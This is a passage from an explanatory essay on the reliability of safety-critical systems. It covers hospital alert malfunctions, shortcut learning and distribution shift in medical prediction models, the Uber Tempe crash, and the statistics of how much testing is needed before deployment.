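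Their survey suggests that the hospital was not unusual. Of 29 chief medical information officers at US healthcare organisations, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and none was totally confident of preventing or detecting all malfunctions before they reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to respond.

Users had reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the collection. In 33 of the 68, alerts appeared when they should not have, and in 18 they failed to appear. These counts are a poor guide to how often each fault occurs, because most of the cases came from interviews and surveys, and staff can describe only the faults they know about. In 31 cases, the rule had worked when it was first released. One alert, for example, recommended blood tests for patients on the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. When a new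 brand arrived, the pharmacy list included it but the rule did not, so doctors whose patients took that brand received no reminder.

### Conflicts, and the cost of adding rules

Rules that are each sensible on their own can give a bad result together. Suppose one rule recommends rapid fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure, and another recommends restricting fluids in severe heart failure. A patient with all of these conditions matches both rules. The designer can decide in advance which rule takes priority, but only if they have thought of such a patient. Otherwise the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as which rule comes first in the file.

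Rules can also interfere with each other without giving contradictory advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists alerts that share a trigger or interrupt overlapping work among the causes of malfunction. In one of the 68 cases, several rules used the same list of codes for coronary artery disease. An engineer edited the list to correct one rule and broke another, not knowing that both used it.

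After a failure, the natural response is to add a rule or an exception. This often fixes the particular problem, but it makes the whole system harder to check. If a system uses n conditions that can each be true or false, the number of possible situations is

2ⁿ

The three-line sepsis alarm has 2³ = 8 possible situations, which a doctor could review in a few minutes. Each new condition doubles the total, so adding pregnancy and heart failure raises it to 32. Ten conditions give 1,024 situations, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion.

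The number of pairs of rules that might interact grows more slowly, as n(n − 1)/2. The 201 alerts in Boston make 20,100 pairs, and one more alert would add another 201. Most of these pairs are unrelated, and many combinations of conditions can't occur, since no patient has a temperature both below 36 °C and above 39 °C. Engineers therefore have much less to check than the formulas suggest. But someone has to work out which combinations matter, and it is easy to miss one, as the engineer who edited the shared list of codes did.

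Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts needed for each computer order, was a commercial success. But it grew to thousands of rules, and its maintainers had to revise a large share of them every year because the company's products kept changing.

### What rules have in their favour

Rules have an advantage after a failure because investigators can read them, provided someone has kept the version that was running at the time. The Warsaw commission could state exactly which conditions had delayed the spoilers and reversers. In Boston, investigators traced the missing lead reminders to two specific conditions, but they had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. The engineers' change log had no entry for the edit, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable.

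People can also check rules for gaps before anyone gets hurt. For a small system, they can list every combination of conditions and confirm that each has a suitable action, and software can do much of this for larger systems. But the check covers only the conditions the designers included. The A320's landing logic would have passed because it gave a definite result for every combination of shock-absorber and wheel-speed readings, even though it had no condition for an aircraft rolling along the runway on one leg.

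Silent failures are easier to find when a rule normally acts often. At one hospital, a fault in the connection to an outside service stopped an alert about medical scans for four days, and no one complained. Automated monitoring detected the failure because the alert had gone from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none. This method works much less well for an emergency shutdown valve that should act once in ten years. Its operators expect it to stay inactive for long periods, so they have to test it deliberately.

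Rules work best in a closed environment, where designers can list nearly everything that may happen and prevent much of the rest. In railway signalling, a section of track is either clear or occupied, and a set of points is in one of a few positions. A railway is also much easier to control than a runway in a thunderstorm. The operator can fence the line and decide which trains use it, which helps explain why driverless trains have run successfully on written rules for decades.

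Hospitals can't stop new drugs from appearing, but they do control their own drug codes. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it, which could have prevented the thyroid failure. They also recommend retesting existing rules after every related edit, which could have caught the lead failure on the day it began.

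## How do learned systems fail?

Investigators in Boston traced the missing lead-test reminders to two conditions that someone had added to a rule. Faults in a learned system are rarely so easy to locate, because engineers usually can't identify a single wrong number in a large neural network. To explain a failure, they have to look at the data the system learned from and at what the fitting procedure rewarded.

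### Errors on familiar cases

A fitting procedure needs a loss function, a formula that scores how far each answer is from the correct one. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the quantity that the procedure tries to make as small as possible:

R = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of training examples, h(x) is the system's answer for the input x, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. Because R is the average loss over all training examples, rare situations hardly affect it. If 10 out of 10,000 training images show a person pushing a bicycle across a road, a system that gets all ten wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. The loss also usually measures how far the system's answer is from the correct one, without accounting for who gets hurt.

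The National Academies note that fitting rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about new inputs. In the 2015 study *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues give an idea of how much error can remain. They had records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died. They fitted five kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients, using 46 facts about each, and tested the models on the other 4,352. The test patients came from the same collection, so they were similar to the patients used for fitting.

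The researchers measured performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The five models scored between 0.843 and 0.857, so even the best ranked about one pair in seven in the wrong order. The similar scores across methods suggest that much of the remaining error came from the data, since one patient can die and another recover even when they match on all 46 facts.

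### How asthma came to look protective

Researchers on a large American project had already run into a more dangerous problem in the mid-1990s, while using pneumonia records to predict which patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

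The project also tried a method that extracts readable if-then rules from records. Its output looked like a rule-based system, but no person had written the rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added risk. The records therefore showed the risk to asthmatic patients who received intensive care, while the hospitals wanted to know which patients needed to be admitted.

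In an invented example, 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home and 5 per cent would die in intensive care, while the death rate for all patients is 11 per cent. Almost every asthmatic patient in the records went to intensive care, so a model learns the 5 per cent figure and ranks asthmatic patients as safer than average. A hospital that follows the model sends them home, where their risk is 20 per cent.

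Testing the model on patients it has not seen does not expose this mistake. Doctors treated the test patients the same way, so a model that rates asthma as protective scores better than one that rates it as dangerous. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, which is what the records contain.

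The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but couldn't inspect the networks to confirm it. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing one weight from negative to positive.

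Choosing a less accurate model over the neural networks meant accepting more ordinary mistakes about patients. Nobody tried the neural networks on patients, so we don't know whether their hidden patterns would have caused more harm than their extra accuracy prevented.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the problem with a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

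log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of facts

Here p is the probability of death, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The asthma pattern appeared again. The earlier project had missed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Their readable model had the highest AUC of the five. A hospital working with a table of 46 facts may therefore not have to give up accuracy to see what a model has learned, but an X-ray with a million pixels doesn't break down into curves like these.

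### Cues that merely accompany the answer

A learned system can also rely on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the pneumonia records, the model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea had not been measured, probably because doctors seldom order that test for people who look healthy. The model was partly using the doctors' judgement, and it would lose that cue in a hospital that tests everyone.

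The best-known examples came from chest X-rays. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. A network could also identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. The Indiana result shows that the network had learned something about pneumonia, but the score of 0.93 greatly overestimated how much.

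Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same weakness in COVID-19 detectors in 2021. Developers had often taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The networks looked nearly perfect on images from those collections and did much worse on images from elsewhere. The researchers traced some decisions to text markers near the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

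Newer and much larger models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues gave leading general-purpose models medical questions without the images that normally accompany them. The models often still chose the right answer, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested six language models on medical exam questions after replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". This made the new option correct without changing the medical reasoning needed to reach it. The models' accuracy fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. Pattern matching may not explain the whole drop, because people also find such options harder. The drops were smallest in models trained to reason at length before answering, which suggests that this weakness can shrink. Developers have since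 released stronger models, so these results may not hold for current ones.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use, can make even a carefully fitted model unreliable. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, built its first sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters. According to Healthcare Innovation, these came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

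*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cutoff the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 septic patients, even though it raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all stays.

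Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher cutoff would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher cutoff would also have missed more patients. Changing the cutoff can't improve the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepts Epic's analysis but objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The model had therefore learned to predict something slightly different from what the Michigan doctors wanted to catch. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so an alarm after the order gives them little new information.

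The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

The patients in a single hospital can change too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after COVID-19 arrived. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

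Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a different fitting method and the option of adjusting the model to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the new version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found that it beat the first version at all four. At a cutoff that caught 60 per cent of septic patients, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

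The cutoff that achieved this ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a cutoff copied from another hospital could perform very differently. The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of septic patients, so the alarm caught 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all septic patients.

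Two other studies ran the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on records from their own hospitals in the Boston area (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's general version at three nearby hospitals without adjusting it (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint). All three studies of the second version calculated the AUC in two ways. One counts each hospital stay once, using its highest score before sepsis began. The other counts each score separately, based on whether sepsis followed within a few hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to act on an alert.

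| Study | Version | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 0.63 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, adjusted locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (next 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, unadjusted | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The unadjusted model did much worse per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Local training may explain much of the difference, but the studies also calculated their figures differently, so the table doesn't show how much it explains.

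Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the second version still depended on doctors' suspicions. When they kept only the scores from before anyone ordered a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Keeping only the scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not cause a similar drop, so the evidence that the model still relied on doctors' suspicions is mixed.

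### Wrong answers with high confidence

An obvious safeguard is to let the system act when it is confident and call a person when it is not. Many learned classifiers do give a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a confidence. They often calculate it from an internal score s:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose an alarm has learned to compute a score, s = 0.1 × (pulse − 130), from patients with pulses between 60 and 160. At a pulse of 130 it gives a probability of 50 per cent, and at 160 about 95 per cent. If a loose sensor reports a pulse of 300, the score is 17 and the alarm gives a probability above 99.9999 per cent, even though the reading is far outside the range of its data.

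Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why a learned system's confidence is unreliable for cases unlike its training examples. Where the system has plenty of examples, a score near the boundary between two answers means that similar cases went both ways, so low confidence is justified. The boundary's position in regions without examples depends on the type of formula the developers chose, so a score far from it gives little reason for confidence.

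Such gaps can lie in the middle of the normal range. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or it was assumed to be normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model still predicts a risk for a patient with a rate of 80. If a hospital began entering everyone's actual heart rate, most of its patients would fall in a range where the training data had no patients.

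Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed the same weakness in image recognition in 2015. They used a search procedure to generate pictures that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, and a leading network classified many of them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Rejecting low-confidence classifications would not have caught any of those, so engineers need some other way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

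### Tiny deliberate changes

An attacker can make an image network misclassify a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. The National Academies show a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, a landmark image network from 2012, classified correctly. After a small change to many pixels, the photograph looked the same to a person, but AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. Engineers call such inputs adversarial examples.

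They are possible because an image contains so many numbers. Take a simplified classifier that multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change goes in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is

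150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

Raising the score from −3 to 3 raises the probability p from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. Random changes of the same size to the input would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02. Ordinary camera noise therefore seldom has such an effect, and a test on ordinary photographs can miss the weakness. The error rate on such photographs is a poor guide to how the system would perform against someone looking for the worst possible input.

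Attacks are harder on a real road, where distance, angle and light keep changing. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did not work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars store a sign once they detect it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent detection in every frame.

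### The Uber crash in Tempe

The software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 lacked memory of earlier detections at a critical point. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs what the software did.

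The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. A learned classifier then classified her, and written rules used that classification to predict where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
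| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when it predicted a new path, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. The rules also treated an object labeled "other" as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as likely to follow the lane.

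Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another written rule stopped it from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. A further rule reserved full braking for avoidable collisions, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently before hitting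 Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB figures suggest that the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's own limits, which were a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a gradual build-up to it. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, about 46 metres away at 2.5 seconds, and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. The software had enough time to stop the car after detecting the pedestrian, but had used most of it before it predicted a collision.

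The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's weak safety management. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and relied on one person to stay alert through long periods when she did not need to intervene.

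Each of the software's rules made some sense if the other parts worked. Discarding an object's history does little harm if labels rarely change, and a one-second delay is less dangerous if the classifier gives several seconds' warning. But the classifier was unstable, and the two rules together used up most of the warning time. After the crash, Uber made two changes that didn't require a more accurate classifier. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when it can't avoid a collision.

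## Can testing before deployment show that a system is reliable enough?

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash dealt with two faults that investigators had already found. A car's safety also depends on faults that nobody has found yet. The most direct way to estimate how often those faults will cause failures is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. A system fit for life-critical use hardly ever fails, so it will usually complete the test without a failure, and testers then have to work out how much evidence of reliability that result provides.

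### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

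p ≈ 3/n

If a sepsis alarm catches 300 septic patients in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 in 100. The true miss rate may be much lower, but a test of 300 patients is too small to establish that. If the alarm misses one patient during the test, about 470 septic patients are needed to support the same claim.

The 95 per cent means that an alarm with a miss rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. If a hospital tested a hundred alarms that each missed 1 case in 100, about five would pass. The 95 per cent is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm meets the target.

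Many medical reliability targets are loose enough to test this way. The Utah hospital's study included 352 septic patients, enough to estimate the share of them that the alarm caught to within about 4 or 5 percentage points, though the estimate applies only to patients like those in the study.

Safety functions need much longer tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that applies the same rule. A function that rarely acts must handle 300 demands without a failure to qualify for SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, and 300,000 for SIL 4. A function that works continuously must run for 3 million hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) for SIL 4.

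### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a car would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. A test against careful and competent drivers would be longer still.

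Driving 275 million miles without a failure would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to measure its failure rate accurately, or to show that it is better than human drivers.

| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
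| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car really is 20 per cent safer, the 11 billion miles in the last row give the test an 80 per cent chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 per cent. If the car were only 5 per cent safer, the test would need 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

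Injury and crash rates take less testing to establish than death rates, and a developer could establish some of them before launch. But a self-driving car can have fewer minor collisions than human drivers and still have more fatal ones, so a good crash record is only indirect evidence about deaths.

Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 20 million by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). That was about 7 per cent of the 275 million miles needed, at minimum, to test the death rate. A growing fleet can eventually drive that far, but if it starts carrying passengers before then, the miles after that no longer count as testing before deployment.

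Adding up a fleet's miles also overstates the evidence if the software changed during testing. Daniels and Tudor argue that testers must start counting again after any change, unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. Developers of automated cars change their software often, so the version they want to release may have few test miles.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure occurred. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which depends on how they model other road users' behavior. They also found that logs that record failures without separating missed cases from false alarms can lead to dangerously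 optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

### Testing to aviation targets

Butler and Finelli's target for aircraft software was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Running ten copies side by side shortens the average wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 shortens it to about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

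Stopping at the first failure also gives a very uncertain estimate. By the 3/n rule, 95 per cent confidence would require the 10,000 copies to run for about 342 years without any failure. According to the same paper's calculations, testing would still take impractically long if each bug were repaired as it appeared.

Testing before deployment is much more practical for a system that rarely makes decisions, because testers can skip the waiting time between them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years for a system that makes one decision a day, and 16 days for one that makes one decision a month. A flight-control computer makes ten or more decisions a second, so there is no waiting time to skip.

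Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a stronger case for testing when programs are small. An automated set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer needs less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests that support a claim of one failure in a million with 99 per cent confidence. Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes only three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, or about 134 million, and the same computer can try them all in under four hours.

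Testing every possible input suits a rule that compares a few readings with thresholds. It is infeasible for a network that processes images, because there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 8-bit greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels.

### When the failure rate is not constant

The calculations so far assume that a system is equally likely to fail on every trial. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is unjustified for most software. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run without failure for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/n rule will then support a claim of at most one failure in about 11,700 hours, but the program will fail the next day. Running 10,000 copies over the same period would not have helped, because they would all have reached 29 February together.

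Defenders of the statistical approach accept that a program always fails in the same way under identical circumstances, but reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so the failures still look random. This is reasonable when the trigger is a pedestrian stepping into the road, but not when it is a calendar date, which is known in advance. The objection doesn't justify shorter tests either, because if the failure rate can change without warning, a clean record is even weaker evidence of reliability than the 3/n rule suggests.

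### Several programs and a vote

Engineers have long hoped to avoid these enormous tests by combining several programs that are each easier to test. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the majority answer wins. With three programs, the vote can go wrong only when at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability of this is approximately

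3p²

If the programs fail independently, each with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per decision, the voting system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹². At one decision a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Testers can establish p with about 3 million trials per program. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the voting system's chance of failing in any given hour could be between zero and about 1 per cent.

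Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million additional inputs and compared their answers with those of a program they trusted.

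Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures.

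Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the mistakes. One explanation they suggested was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

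These were short programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. The systems produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of them failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which Knight and Leveson had also used and had considered sound.

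Voting still helped considerably. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But a clean record over a million inputs is evidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Knight and Leveson pointed out that each input represents an unusual event, and that if such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of use. Even with that generous conversion, the test supports an upper limit of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, some 18,000 times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹.

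Engineers also cannot establish by testing that programs fail independently, because measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two programs fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independent programs would. A 100-year test of the pair would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

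### Starting from what engineers already know

Nobody approves an aircraft on test hours alone. Engineers also know how a system was designed, who checked it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their 1993 paper on how far such evidence can go. They had concluded that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind, but that the result often falls several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. By 2011 some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newly proposed reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

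Littlewood and Strigini add that good engineering practice is evidence that a program contains no faults. It provides little evidence of how often the program will fail if it does contain one, so a standard's list of good practices can't establish a failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues developed a way to combine such evidence with road tests. It uses Bayesian inference, in which an engineer states how confident they are before the test and then updates that confidence with the results. Engineers can seldom justify a detailed opinion about every possible failure rate. The method therefore asks for only a few beliefs, chiefly the probability θ that the car already meets a strict goal ε, and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is no higher than p is at least

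θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The second term in the brackets stands for a car that is just slightly too dangerous, which is the hardest kind to detect. Setting the result to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε)

If p is the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the goal ε is a hundred times stricter, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before the road test that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
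|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 80 per cent | 144 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

Well-founded confidence of 90 per cent before testing cuts the required distance to a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. At 95 per cent the car needs no road test, because the engineer has assumed what the test was supposed to show. The dispute is then about what justifies that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check it by conventional methods and compare it with similar systems that proved free of faults. It is much harder to justify 90 per cent confidence in a neural network that has to recognise pedestrians.

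The benefit also depends on nobody dying during the test. If one person dies, an engineer who started at 90 per cent needs about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. This assumes that even a perfect automated car would cause one death in 10¹⁵ miles, for example through a burst tyre. After a death, the pessimistic assumption is that any car that meets the goal is nearly perfect. Such a car would almost certainly have completed the test without killing anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

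### Simulated miles

By 2020 Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, 36 times the distance that RAND calculated for a test without deaths. If simulated miles were as good evidence of safety as real ones, simulation would largely solve the problem of distance.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator reproduces real conditions and whether the test oracle, the program that marks each answer right or wrong, makes mistakes. More tests don't reduce these doubts. A 1 per cent chance that the oracle overlooks a whole class of dangerous errors is still 1 per cent after ten billion simulated miles.

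A simulator for automated driving has to reproduce both the sensors and other people's behaviour. Many tests could leave out the camera and give the planning software the position of every object, but such tests would have missed the unstable classifier in the Tempe crash. Simulated drivers who always react sensibly to the car will also make the car look safer than it is.

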